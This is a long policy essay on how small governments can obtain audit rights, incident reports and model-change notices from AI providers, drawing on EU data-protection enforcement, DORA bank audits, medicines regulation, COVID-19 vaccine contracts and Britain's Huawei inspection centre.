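The decision also relied on reports from the Dutch justice ministry because they covered the same or similar products and data flows. The reports were public, so the regulator, which had its own legal powers, could use the Dutch findings without repeating every test.

The EDPS addressed its orders to the Commission, not to Microsoft. According to EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024), the Commission had until 9 December 2024 to stop data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries whose privacy laws the EU had not recognised as adequate, and to bring the rest of its use of the software into line with the law. Both the Commission and Microsoft asked the EU's courts to annul the decision, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*. So a customer that depends on a supplier may side with it against a regulator that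 is trying to strengthen the customer's position.

But the Commission also changed the contract. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, closed the case on 11 July 2025. He concluded in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (Wiewiórowski, 2025) that the Commission now controlled what happened in its use of the service. The amended contract specified the data, the purposes and the countries to which data could go. It also gave Microsoft binding instructions and tightened the rules on notifying the Commission of demands for its data. The Commission had taken measures to keep these limits in place even if Microsoft changed how the services worked.

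That last measure is the closest these cases come to protection against silent model changes. Microsoft can still change the software, but the measure specifies what must remain true when it does. A ministry could try the same approach with an AI provider that refuses to freeze a model.

Critics thought the EDPS had closed the case too easily. PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* contrasts the closure with testimony given a month earlier by Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Carniaux said under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's permission. An audit can show whether such a transfer has happened, but it cannot cancel an American legal order, and it could not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026.

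The Commission's bargaining position improved once it could tell Microsoft that a data protection order barred it from accepting the old terms. A small state's data protection authority could strengthen its own ministries' position with a similar order. Microsoft had a strong reason to help the Commission comply, since the Commission leads the purchasing of its products for EU bodies, but an AI provider might prefer to lose a small ministry as a customer rather than change its terms. Small EU agencies share the Commission's licensing agreement and so get terms that few of them could have negotiated alone.

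### An audit clause that small banks don't have to win

In its outsourcing guidelines, the European Banking Authority expected banks to be able to audit their cloud suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, then made such a right compulsory for technology services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions.

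Article 30 of DORA requires the contract to give the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They may copy relevant documents on site, and no other clause or company policy may obstruct these rights. The firm breaks the law if it signs without the clause. A small bank in Latvia can therefore tell a supplier that the law requires the clause, and every other bank in the EU must ask for it too.

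Suppliers can still try to narrow the right, for example by limiting how often a customer may use it. *Audit frequency limitations* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator ESMA, says that a supplier may not impose a maximum number of audits. A firm and its supplier may agree on a number, but the firm must still be able to carry out an extra audit when it needs one, such as when it doubts that the supplier is performing properly. OpenAI's standard limit of one audit a year would fail this test unless the contract also allowed extra audits.

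*Dora delay leaves EU banks fighting for their audit rights*, a 2025 Risk.net article, reports that banks were still struggling to obtain these audit rights after DORA took effect. One firm, in a query to the EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, called the word "unrestricted" very troublesome and asked how it fitted with other rules.

The smallest firms can have a weaker right. An exception in the same article allows a microenterprise to agree to let an independent auditor appointed by the supplier exercise its audit rights. The firm avoids the cost of an inspection and can ask the auditor for information at any time, but the supplier chooses the auditor, which was one of the EDPS's objections to Microsoft's terms. A small government should expect AI providers to offer a similar compromise, and could ask for a veto over the choice of auditor.

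American banks are still asking for the audit rights that DORA requires. ABA Banking Journal (2025) sets out recommendations that cloud companies let each bank audit all key facilities at least once a year, on site or remotely. It also notes that joint audits can help if their scope is right.

DORA gives a ministry no rights because it is not a bank, but the ministry can learn from the terms that banks in its country obtain. A provider that has signed an unrestricted audit clause with a small bank using its model for fraud detection will find it harder to tell that country's health ministry that such a clause is impossible. The bank may be unable to show the ministry its contract, but the financial regulator could at least say whether such clauses exist.

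### How a pooled audit works

Few small banks could send a team to inspect Amazon, but they can join a pooled audit, in which one inspection of a supplier is done on behalf of many customers. The best-documented pooled audits are those by the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a non-profit association of European financial institutions founded in 2017. *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021) reports that CCAG had 39 members when it audited Google Cloud in 2020. It had more than 50 by its 2023 audit of AWS.

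The auditors in 2023 first chose which services, regions and controls to examine. They used the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security requirements published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AWS then briefed them on its systems in Paris, Barcelona and London. They inspected evidence through a secure website and at Amazon's offices in Virginia, where they read policies, checked samples of records and questioned specialists. The next audit ran from February to December 2024, with all fieldwork on site at two locations in Europe and North America. It covered how AWS detects incidents, preserves evidence for investigators, controls privileged staff and manages changes to its systems.

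Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank who took part in the 2020 audit of Google, said that regulators treat a cloud company's controls as part of the bank's own and expect the bank to audit them. She said Google gave the auditors extensive insight into its processes and live systems. The audit took about six months and was entirely remote because of the pandemic.

These audits clearly took place, and they went deeper than a SOC 2 report that a customer downloads. It is much harder to judge how rigorous they were, because the detailed accounts come from AWS and Google, which had an incentive to quote the auditors' compliments. AWS says that only the participants and their regulators may see the results, so a bank outside the group can learn that an audit happened but not what it found. The Dutch assessments of Microsoft, by contrast, are public.

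EIOPA's *DORA 252* confirms that banks and other financial firms may pool their audits and share an auditor, but the management of each firm remains responsible for the auditor, scope, frequency and method. Each firm must also keep the right to conduct its own audit. If governments followed the same rule, Estonia could share an inspection of OpenAI with Latvia and Lithuania but should keep its own right to ask about an incident in an Estonian school.

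### Direct supervision of the largest suppliers

DORA also lets supervisors inspect some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU's three financial supervisory authorities chose them. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then considered how heavily the sector relied on each supplier and how hard that supplier would be to replace. On 18 November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's European cloud businesses.

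Each of these companies must appoint a legal entity as a contact and pay annual supervision fees, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Under Article 39 of DORA, the lead supervisor may enter and inspect a supplier's head office, operations centre or other premises. A small bank benefits from this supervision even if it never uses its own audit clause.

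These powers may be weaker in practice over companies headquartered in the United States. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European supervisors will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but they may join it. Officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision as banks grow more dependent on them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). První zprávy's *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026) reports that Denis Beau, a deputy governor of the French central bank, told the conference that 60% of serious incidents reported to supervisors in France were directly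 or indirectly linked to outside suppliers.

Such supervision would address some of a government's concerns better than others. Financial supervisors want to know whether banks could keep working if a model failed or became unavailable, so they would have reason to look closely at outages, security and withdrawals of service, but little reason to review the advice an AI tutor gives teenagers.

The register is easier to copy than the inspections. A small government could require every public body to record which models it uses, which supplier it gets them from and what it uses them for. The government would then know which provider to approach first, and which clinics to warn when a model is about to be shut down.

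### What carries over to AI models

Cloud auditors mostly ask questions that have definite answers, such as whether Word on an iPhone sends data to a marketing company, or whether data goes only to the countries listed in a contract. A model's behaviour is harder to judge. An assistant for nurses that gets 90% of questions right may be better than the old reference book or dangerously bad, and auditors have no general rule for deciding which. Some questions about AI, however, have more definite answers than they first appear to.

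| Question about the AI tutor | What an auditor would compare | Is there a standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Did pupils' chats leave the agreed countries? | Transfer records and the contract | Yes, if the contract lists the countries |
| Did the model change between January and June? | Release records and notices to customers | Yes, if the contract defines a change |
| When did staff first learn of the dieting fault? | Internal reports and the deadline for telling customers | Yes, if the contract sets a deadline |
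| Is the tutor's advice about food safe enough? | Test conversations and experts' judgements | No general one |

The first three questions are about what a company did, and auditors already know how to answer those. Pooled cloud audits examine logging, incident detection and change management. The Cloud Security Alliance has begun to extend its cloud matrix to AI. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* tells auditors to check, for example, whether a company has a proper audit plan and whether senior managers oversee it.

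The record of changes is probably the best thing for small governments to ask for first. This is a much narrower request than access to a model's weights, and the record would reveal changes that a customer's own tests had missed or could not explain. The contract would have to define "change" broadly enough to cover changes to the hidden instructions and safety filters around the model.

For the fourth question, a ministry can write its own standard. The contract could name the national test set. If the score fell by more than five percentage points, the contract could require the provider to explain the decline within two weeks, or it could let the ministry leave with a refund. The ministry has to keep the questions private, so the provider would reasonably object that it could not check the score. A university that both sides trust could hold the questions and mark the answers. The clause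 would give both sides a score to discuss, though it would not settle how good a medical assistant ought to be.

The Dutch findings also had legal force that most findings about AI behaviour lack, because a department that ignored a high privacy risk reported by SLM Rijk might be breaking the GDPR. A health ministry that publishes an equally careful report on a model's vague answers about feverish babies may have no comparable law to cite. For its own purchases, it could create a rule forbidding public bodies to use a model for medical advice until the model has passed a national test. The rule would bind the buyers, as DORA binds banks, and would not need the provider's consent.

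The length of audits is a harder problem. The 2024 audit of AWS took most of a year, and six years passed between the EDPS's first investigation and the closure of the Microsoft case. Microsoft still sold Word when the case closed, but Anthropic can withdraw a model on 60 days' notice, so an AI audit that took as long might finish after the model had been retired. Auditors would do better to examine how a provider tests and announces its models, which may change little from one model to the next, and leave the monthly checks of the model's answers to the customer.

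## Small states as buyers of medicines and vaccines

Medicines regulators already divide the work in a similar way. A few large ones examine how a company tests and makes a drug, while smaller ones use their reports and monitor the drug's effects in their own countries. Few small countries could assess a new cancer treatment from scratch, but their regulators usually know a good deal about the drugs in their hospitals. Governments get almost all of this information by licensing drugs rather than by buying them.

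### How a small regulator uses a larger one's work

Regulators call this reliance. In a presentation for the World Health Organization (WHO), Sillo (2024) defines it as an act in which one authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments" from elsewhere. The smaller authority still makes its own decision and is responsible for it.

A drug company first applies to a well-staffed regulator, or to the WHO's assessment programme, and hands over its trial results and manufacturing details. Specialists check the data, inspect the factories and write reports that contain far more than the public summary. If the company then applies in Rwanda, it agrees to let the first assessor share these reports with Rwanda's regulator, which promises to keep them confidential. The regulator's staff check that the product is the same one, then concentrate on local differences, such as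 whether it will survive storage in a hot clinic. They can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions.

Registration through a sharing scheme can be quick. The WHO reports that 41 national regulators have joined its scheme for diagnostic tests, and that countries registered 38 products through it in 71 days on average. EU members go further by accepting a single EU licence for many new medicines, and each has a seat on the committee that reviews the evidence.

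Under a procedure set out by the WHO (2018), a stronger regulator's reports can be passed on only if the manufacturer consents. Manufacturers often have good reason to do so. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025), from the drug industry's international trade body, supports reliance because it reduces duplicate work and makes reviews more predictable. An AI provider might also support reliance if thirty governments each sent it a different questionnaire.

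The equivalent for AI would be access to another government's evaluations. For example, Estonia's education ministry might read the British institute's unpublished findings on a model instead of asking OpenAI for a separate test. The provider would have to agree in advance, because standard contracts and testing agreements usually keep such findings confidential.

Governments would also have to decide whose tests to trust. The WHO is replacing the label "stringent regulatory authority" with "WHO-listed authority", which is meant to rest on a more transparent assessment of a regulator's performance. No such list exists for AI testers, although the EU's AI Office might one day belong on one.

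A pill works in much the same way in Estonia as in Germany, but a model may give worse advice in Estonian than in German. A ministry that trusts another government's report could reasonably use its findings on a provider's security or a model's ability to write malicious code, though it would still need its own test set for an AI tutor that teaches in the local language.

### Inspections, side effects and changes to a product

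Regulators also share factory inspections. More than 50 authorities exchange information through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme. A regulator that cannot send anyone to a factory can do a desk assessment instead, and WHO's *Good practices for desk assessment of compliance with good manufacturing practices* explains how to use another regulator's documents in place of an inspection.

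Inspectors read batch records, which show what went into each lot of a medicine and how the lot performed in tests. These records are the closest equivalent in medicines to an AI provider's logs, because they let an investigator establish what the product was on a particular day. Batch records contain nothing about patients, but chat logs may contain details as private as a sixteen-year-old's account of her eating, so governments could not share the logs as freely.

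Side-effect reports for medicines correspond to incident reports in AI. A company with an EU licence must report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days of learning about it, even if the patient lives outside the EU. Because a suspicion is enough to trigger this duty, a drug company could not wait to report until it understood more of the facts, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach.

Doctors and patients can also report side effects directly, so regulators do not depend entirely on the company. Countries pool their reports in a WHO database run from Uppsala, Sweden. According to WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), one purpose of relying on others is to free national staff for work that nobody else can do, such as monitoring safety in their own country. A small government could set up similar reporting for AI without asking any provider.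 It would need a form for teachers and nurses to report dangerous answers, someone to read the reports, and an arrangement to compare them with other countries' reports.

The rules on changes are probably the most useful for a ministry to copy. EU law grades changes to a medicine by risk. The company can make a minor change and report it later. For a moderate change, it must notify the regulator and wait 30 days for any objections, and for a major one it needs approval. A contract for an AI tutor could use the same grades. The provider could correct a spelling mistake in the tutor's hidden instructions and list it at the end of the year, but it would have to give 30 days' notice of a new safety filter and get the ministry's consent to replace the model. A provider might accept this even if it would never agree to seek consent for every change.

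All these duties come with the licence, so a company owes them however little the country buys, and the health minister does not have to negotiate for them.

### Joint purchasing

Small countries have tried to improve their position as buyers by joining together. Belgium and the Netherlands started the Beneluxa Initiative in 2015 to assess and negotiate over expensive medicines, and Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland joined later. Belgium and the Netherlands failed to reach a joint deal on the cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi in 2017, but reached one in 2018 on Spinraza, which treats a muscle-wasting disease. In 2021 Ireland joined them in a deal on Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the same disease. The prices are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the countries saved by negotiating together.

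Denmark, Norway and Iceland have held joint tenders mainly for older hospital medicines, for which the concern is often supply. A manufacturer may not bother to ship a cheap antibiotic to Iceland alone, which has fewer than 400,000 people, but it may ship the drug there as part of a larger Nordic order.

Neither group offers much of a precedent for audit rights. The Beneluxa countries save staff time by sharing their assessments of whether a drug is worth its price, but they write those assessments themselves. The buyers had little reason to bargain for safety data because their regulators already received it.

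### What the COVID-19 vaccine contracts gave buyers

The EU tested joint buying on a much larger scale with its vaccine purchases in 2020 and 2021. The European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) reports that the Commission signed 11 contracts worth about €71 billion on behalf of all 27 members. Representatives of seven countries, each with at least ten million people, took part in the negotiations. Estonia and Malta each had a seat on the board that approved the results, and they got the same contracts as Germany.

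Those contracts contain something close to a change notice. Four require the manufacturer to tell the Commission if it intends to use additional factories outside the EU, and four others require the Commission's consent. The Commission wanted these terms mainly to secure supply, but they show that a large buyer can negotiate some influence over how a supplier makes its product.

The early contracts were weak on delivery. AstraZeneca supplied 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of 120 million, and its contract specified no remedy. The Commission sued, and a Brussels court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each dose it missed. Four of the later contracts include discounts for late delivery. The auditors concluded that the Commission had limited leverage over supply problems, even with such a large order.

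The United States got considerably more: five of its six agreements let government officials work inside the manufacturers' facilities, where they could see production problems directly. This is the best example in this section of a buyer obtaining on-site access through a contract. But the American government had committed at least $28.2 billion and could by law put its orders ahead of other buyers'.

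South Africa's experience is closer to what a small state could expect, although South Africa is not one itself. It ordered just over 20 million doses on 30 March 2021 under a *Manufacturing and Supply Agreement* (2021) between Pfizer and the National Department of Health. The table compares what the agreement gave South Africa as a buyer with what medicines regulators normally receive.

| Closest kind of AI access | What a medicines regulator can get | What South Africa got as a buyer |
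|---|---|---|
| Logs | Batch records, through its own inspection or another regulator's report | A duty on both sides to keep records, but not to show them to each other |
| Evaluations | Trial data and other regulators' assessments | Information about the vaccine's development on reasonable request |
| Incident reports | Reports of serious suspected side effects, within 15 days in the EU | Pfizer's account of what it did about quality complaints that South Africa made |
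| Model-change notices | Notice or a request for approval, depending on the risk | Written notice of revised specifications, with no minimum period |

Pfizer did not have to respond to requests for local testing or for the documents that regulators use to check individual batches. South Africa also had to obtain exemptions from any national requirements, including laboratory tests, that would have delayed supply. The state therefore gave up some of its powers of inspection to make the purchase.

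South Africa still received safety data, but as a regulator rather than as a buyer. Its national medicines authority, SAHPRA, used a rolling review, in which companies sent it information as it became available (SAHPRA, 2021). If Pfizer had not needed a licence, the health department would have had only what is listed in the right-hand column of the table.

#### Liability

Under the same agreement, South Africa had to cover Pfizer's losses from almost any claim about the vaccine and set up a compensation fund. It also had to pay for any recalls unless Pfizer or its staff had deliberately caused the harm. It acknowledged that the vaccine's long-term effects were unknown. EU members accepted some of this risk too, but according to the European Court of Auditors, they did not have to pay if the harm came from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of EU manufacturing rules.

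There was a case for indemnifying vaccine manufacturers in 2021, when they were supplying new vaccines at great speed and governments wanted them to. But a seller that will not pay for a fault has less reason to look for one. Licensing still gave vaccine manufacturers a reason to look, whereas a ministry that gave an AI provider a similar indemnity would usually have no licence to rely on.

#### The size of the order

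Smaller buyers did not always get worse terms. *Pfizer's Power*, by the American campaign group Public Citizen, compares nine of the company's agreements. Albania's draft agreement was for 500,000 doses at $12 each, the same price Colombia and Peru paid for 10 million. Brazil, which ordered 100 million, paid $10. The draft let Pfizer change Albania's delivery schedule during shortages, and Albania would be "deemed to agree" to the changes. The contracts with Brazil and Colombia also let Pfizer change their schedules. Brazil publicly called several of Pfizer's terms unfair and abusive in January 2021, but had accepted most of them by mid-March.

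South Africa did a little better by holding out. Public Citizen says Pfizer reportedly dropped a demand for sole discretion over the guarantees South Africa would have to provide. The concession was probably narrow, because the signed contract still lets Pfizer decide at its sole discretion whether the country has protected it well enough against claims.

Governments signed these contracts in a year when every manufacturer was short of doses and people were dying. A ministry that wants an AI tutor can wait six months or try another company, so it should be able to refuse terms that Brazil had to accept. The similar treatment of Albania and Brazil suggests that a buyer's alternatives may matter more than the size of its order.

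#### Secrecy

Secrecy made it hard for buyers to compare prices. South Africa could not reveal its price without Pfizer's consent, but Pfizer could disclose it to any foreign government that asked. Medical Brief reports that South Africa paid $10 a dose, about 48% more than the $6.75 the African Union was reportedly charged. Public Citizen puts the EU's price at $18.60. A South African negotiator who knew the African Union and EU prices would have had a much better idea of what to ask for.

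The public learned the terms of South Africa's vaccine contracts only after the Health Justice Initiative, a campaign group, went to court. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2023), the judge ordered the health department to release all the records requested and held that the duty to disclose in the public interest continues in an emergency. The group's copy of the Pfizer contract is dated September 2023, almost two and a half years after the contract was signed.

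Other contracts became public sooner. Knowledge Ecology International, another campaign group, obtained the Dominican Republic's preliminary terms through a freedom of information request, according to Public Citizen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on them in *Vaccine contract forces Dominican Republic government to pay if Pfizer makes mistakes* (2021). The terms needed approval from the country's congress, and its Senate now has the full *Manufacturing and Supply Agreement* (2021) with Pfizer on its website, although its cover is marked "confidential". A state that requires its parliament to approve large AI contracts may find it easier to publish them, because the provider knows about the requirement before it signs.

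Official auditors can also fail to get records. The European Court of Auditors asked for records of the preliminary talks on the EU's largest vaccine contract, which was for 900 million Pfizer doses with an option on 900 million more, and received none. The president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, had conducted those talks. In May 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give a journalist access to von der Leyen's text messages with Pfizer's chief executive (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23*, 2025). By then most of the vaccines had long since been delivered or had expired.

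### Israel's data and Iceland's offer

A small country may have something to offer besides money. Israel, with about nine million people, exchanged national health data for vaccines. Iceland sought a similar deal but failed to get one.

The Israeli Ministry of Health and Pfizer signed the *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement* on 6 January 2021. The ministry was to send Pfizer national counts of cases, hospital admissions, deaths and vaccinations each week, broken down by age and other characteristics. In return, Pfizer would deliver doses fast enough to keep the vaccination campaign going until Israel reached herd immunity, according to Globes' *Israel publishes Pfizer vaccine data deal details*. Four weeks into 2021, 34% of Israelis had received at least one dose, compared with 11% of people in Britain, the next fastest country.

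Data were only part of the reason Israel obtained vaccines quickly. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* cites a report that Israel paid $23.50 a dose while the EU and the United States paid $15 to $20. *Israel’s rapid rollout of vaccinations for COVID-19* also points to the prime minister's personal involvement, a skilled purchasing office and the companies' belief that Israel could show the world what a fast campaign would achieve. It concludes that the data agreement appears to have increased supply from January onwards.

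Before Christmas 2020, Iceland's chief epidemiologist, Þórólfur Guðnason, and Kári Stefánsson, the head of the genetics company deCODE, asked Pfizer for 500,000 doses of its COVID-19 vaccine, enough to vaccinate about 70% of the population by the end of March. In return, they offered a study of herd immunity. Few places were better suited to such a study, because deCODE had sequenced the virus from every case in the country, as *Iceland wants Pfizer to conduct a nationwide COVID-19 study* (Brown and Sigurdardottir, 2021) reports.

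But Iceland had too few infections. Pfizer told the Icelanders on 9 February that a study was unlikely to produce useful results, and Guðnason said the two sides had never had even a draft agreement (Hafstað, 2021, *Pfizer Decides Against Study in Iceland*). The country's success in controlling the virus had made its data less valuable to the company. Pfizer's existing study in Israel may also have mattered, because a second national study usually teaches a company less than the first.

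A government that offers an AI provider a national pilot faces the same problem, because the provider decides what the pilot is worth. OpenAI is already studying more than 9,000 Estonian pupils, so another country that offers a similar group may get little in return. It might do better to offer something scarcer, such as thousands of doctor-marked medical answers in its own language.

The government should also ask for something different from what Israel wanted. Israel needed doses, which were scarce. Any ministry can buy access to most AI models, so it should ask for information in return for its data. Israel's agreement is a poor model for this because Pfizer was to share safety and efficacy data from other countries only according to its own "reasonable determination". An education ministry should instead list what it wants, such as a monthly summary of every confirmed case in which the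 tutor gave a child dangerous advice, wherever it happened.

Other parts of the agreement are worth copying. Israel remained free to analyse its own data and publish the results. It sent national totals. *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine against SARS-CoV-2 variant Beta (B.1.351)*, a later joint study with Pfizer, states that the two sides exchanged no data on individuals. A school system could likewise run the provider's analysis on its own computers and hand over only the tables. Israel published the agreement within 11 days, although it blacked out the whole section on liability.

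The weekly exchange helped both sides, since Israel could stop sending figures if deliveries slowed. A ministry that hands over three years of pupils' chats on the first day has nothing left to withhold, and it may not get the chats back. Pfizer had no duty to return or destroy Israel's data when the project ended, and an AI provider might already have trained a model on the chats.

### Buying rules as a partial licence

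The comparison with medicines has one large flaw, because a company needs a licence to sell a medicine but not to sell most AI models. A drug company that refuses to hand over its trial data loses the whole national market, including private clinics and pharmacies, while an AI provider that turns down a ministry's request loses at most one customer.

WHO's *Good regulatory practices in the regulation of medical products* justifies licensing on the ground that people who use medicines cannot usually judge their quality. A pupil who asks a chatbot about dieting cannot usually judge the quality of the answer either, which is a reasonable argument for licensing some AI models too. But if a small state required licences on its own, providers might leave.

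Some AI products already need regulatory approval, because software that helps diagnose patients is often a medical device. Guidance from IMDRF (2026), an international group of device regulators, applies reliance to all medical devices, including reviews of later changes. The nurses' assistant for feverish babies might well be a medical device. But a health ministry that built it on a provider's API could count as its manufacturer, and would then have to give the regulator evidence about the model that it had no right to demand from the provider.

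Defenders of purchasing can reply that a government can set conditions without a licensing law. It could forbid every public body to buy a model, or accept one free, unless the provider has supplied test results and agreed to report incidents and give graded notice of changes. Where the state runs most schools and clinics, such a rule would cover much of the use that worries people. It would also be easy to enforce against the provider, because the state would only have to stop buying.

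This is a good reply, but the rule would not cover the Estonian pupils who use ordinary ChatGPT at home, and it would not give anyone the power to enter a provider's offices. Ministers would also be tempted to waive it for a company that promised a new laboratory. South Africa's vaccine contract shows how a seller can put such waivers in the purchase contract, so parliament should set the conditions in a statute that no contract can override.

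The conditions must also require little work from providers. Drug companies sometimes don't apply for a licence in a small country because sales there would not cover the cost of the paperwork, and reliance helps by letting them reuse documents they have already written. A buying rule could likewise accept the documentation that providers prepare for European builders and the findings of a recognised testing institute, while the ministry ran the national test set itself. The provider would have little new to write, but it would still have to promise incident reports and notice of changes, which are the terms it is most likely to resist.

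## Inspection of telecom equipment and foreign software

Some suppliers have let governments read their source code, the text programmers write that is then translated into a working program. The best-documented case is in Banbury, England, where vetted specialists began examining equipment from the Chinese network company Huawei in 2010. They found hundreds of faults and got many repaired. They also spent years trying to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in Britain's networks, a problem that anyone inspecting an AI model will also face.

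### The Huawei centre in Britain

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not raise the security risk with ministers until 2006, according to the parliamentary inquiry *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2013). As other operators began to buy from Huawei, the government persuaded the company to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) under a written agreement.

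Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 22 in January 2013 and 39 at the end of 2020. All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, which typically took six months to obtain. The committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ disagreed, arguing that Huawei's own employees could use the company's internal defect database and had more influence over its engineers than any outside contractor would.

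The UK's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Review by the National Security Adviser* (2013) settled the dispute largely in GCHQ's favour. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone it did not employ. But the review gave GCHQ the lead in appointing the centre's senior staff and recommended an oversight board.

The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei and the telecom operators. The board made public reports every year to the National Security Adviser. The government also paid the accountancy firm EY to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. EY found no major problem, although in 2020 Huawei was late delivering equipment for six of the centre's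 nine requests.

The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw threatened the whole country, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details until Britain had protected itself, as it did in 2019.

Huawei's funding of the centre does not seem to have softened the conclusions. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering, and all the board's members, including Huawei's, agreed to it. A government therefore need not reject on principle an AI provider's offer to pay for an inspection centre, but it should insist on choosing the senior staff and what they inspect.

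### What the inspectors found

In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. One was the software for a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network. An older release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. The newer release had only six copies, but some of its code still had publicly known flaws, the oldest known since 2006.

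The inspectors also found commands with "safe" in their names that developers had redefined to run the unsafe versions. Huawei's rules required the safe commands, so an auditor who read only the rules, or searched the code for the right names, would have concluded that programmers were complying. This is a good reason to inspect the product as well as the company's policies, which are the main subject of many security audits.

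The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. But the inspectors could not have ruled out a well-hidden back door. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee that nobody could check more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything.

Inspection led to repairs but did not improve Huawei's engineering overall. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had replaced or updated about half of the circuit boards that ran an obsolete operating system. Huawei also fixed serious flaws in its broadband equipment, but one of the fixes added a command that switched off other protections. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but the NCSC never saw a plan that it found credible. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* found "no overall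 improvement" in quality during 2020.

In July 2020 the government decided that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The immediate cause was a change in American sanctions, not the faults found in Banbury. The sanctions meant Huawei would have to replace American components, and the NCSC doubted that it could give sufficient assurance about some of the altered products. The centre, as part of Huawei's British business, also had trouble obtaining some testing tools because of the sanctions until Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020. Like the American order that interrupted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the sanctions show that a third government can disrupt an arrangement between a supplier and its inspectors.

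### Matching the inspected product to the deployed one

A base station runs a binary, a string of ones and zeros that software called a compiler produces from source code. An inspector who has read the source code therefore has to show that it produces the binary in use. HCSEC's method was to rebuild the product from the source code with the same tools, compare the result with Huawei's official version, and explain any differences. The board called a successful match "binary equivalence".

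The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* (2020), the centre appears to have received complete code only from 2017. Its inspectors had therefore been examining an incomplete product for about seven years.

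Having the complete source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's process for building its software was disorderly. Its build computers still held files from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could turn the same source code into different binaries. When the centre finally matched one product's binary to its source code, for a piece of broadband equipment, no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each had taken special effort. A match also does not establish the software's quality, since the source code itself may be bad.

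Huawei also supplied different versions to different customers. Britain's four operators used five versions of its 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from a global product line, but the board saw no evidence of this and concluded that Britain could not benefit from other countries' analysis. Likewise, a small state that read the board's reports learned a lot about Huawei's engineering, but could not assume that its own base stations had the same faults or fixes.

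After inspectors examine an AI model at its provider's offices, a health ministry may want to know whether its nurses are using that same model. In one respect this is easier than checking a base station, because a model's weights are stored in files, and software can calculate a short fingerprint of them that changes if anyone alters a single number. The inspectors could record the fingerprint and compare it with that of the model in service, without rebuilding anything.

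The second fingerprint is harder to get. British operators had Huawei's binaries in their own equipment, whereas a closed AI model runs on computers that the ministry can't examine. The provider would have to supply the fingerprint, and the ministry would have to trust it unless the provider used a processor that certifies which software it is running. Statistical tests on the model's answers can suggest that the model has changed, but not that it is the one the inspectors saw.

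The fingerprint would also have to cover the hidden instructions and safety filters around the model. A provider may have good reasons to run several variants, such as a compressed copy for busy periods. A contract could allow this by listing the fingerprint of each approved variant. The provider would then breach the contract if it switched the nurses' assistant to an unlisted one.

### Viewing centres

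Other suppliers offer governments a visit instead of a permanent team. Microsoft (2003) announced its Government Security Program in January 2003, with Russia and NATO the first to sign up. The company was under pressure from Linux, a free operating system whose source code anyone can read and change. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments* (2003) mentions German and French interest in such software, and eWeek's *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* lists Singapore among the governments whose agencies already used Linux.

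Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first centre in Zurich in 2018 after regulators asked how its products worked and where it stored data. Huawei opened a centre in Brussels in 2019 where customers and outside testers could examine its products.

| Programme | Who may enter | What they can see | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCSEC in Banbury | Vetted staff on Huawei's payroll | Source code, build tools and equipment for products used in Britain | Test and rebuild products, and report faults to the government and operators |
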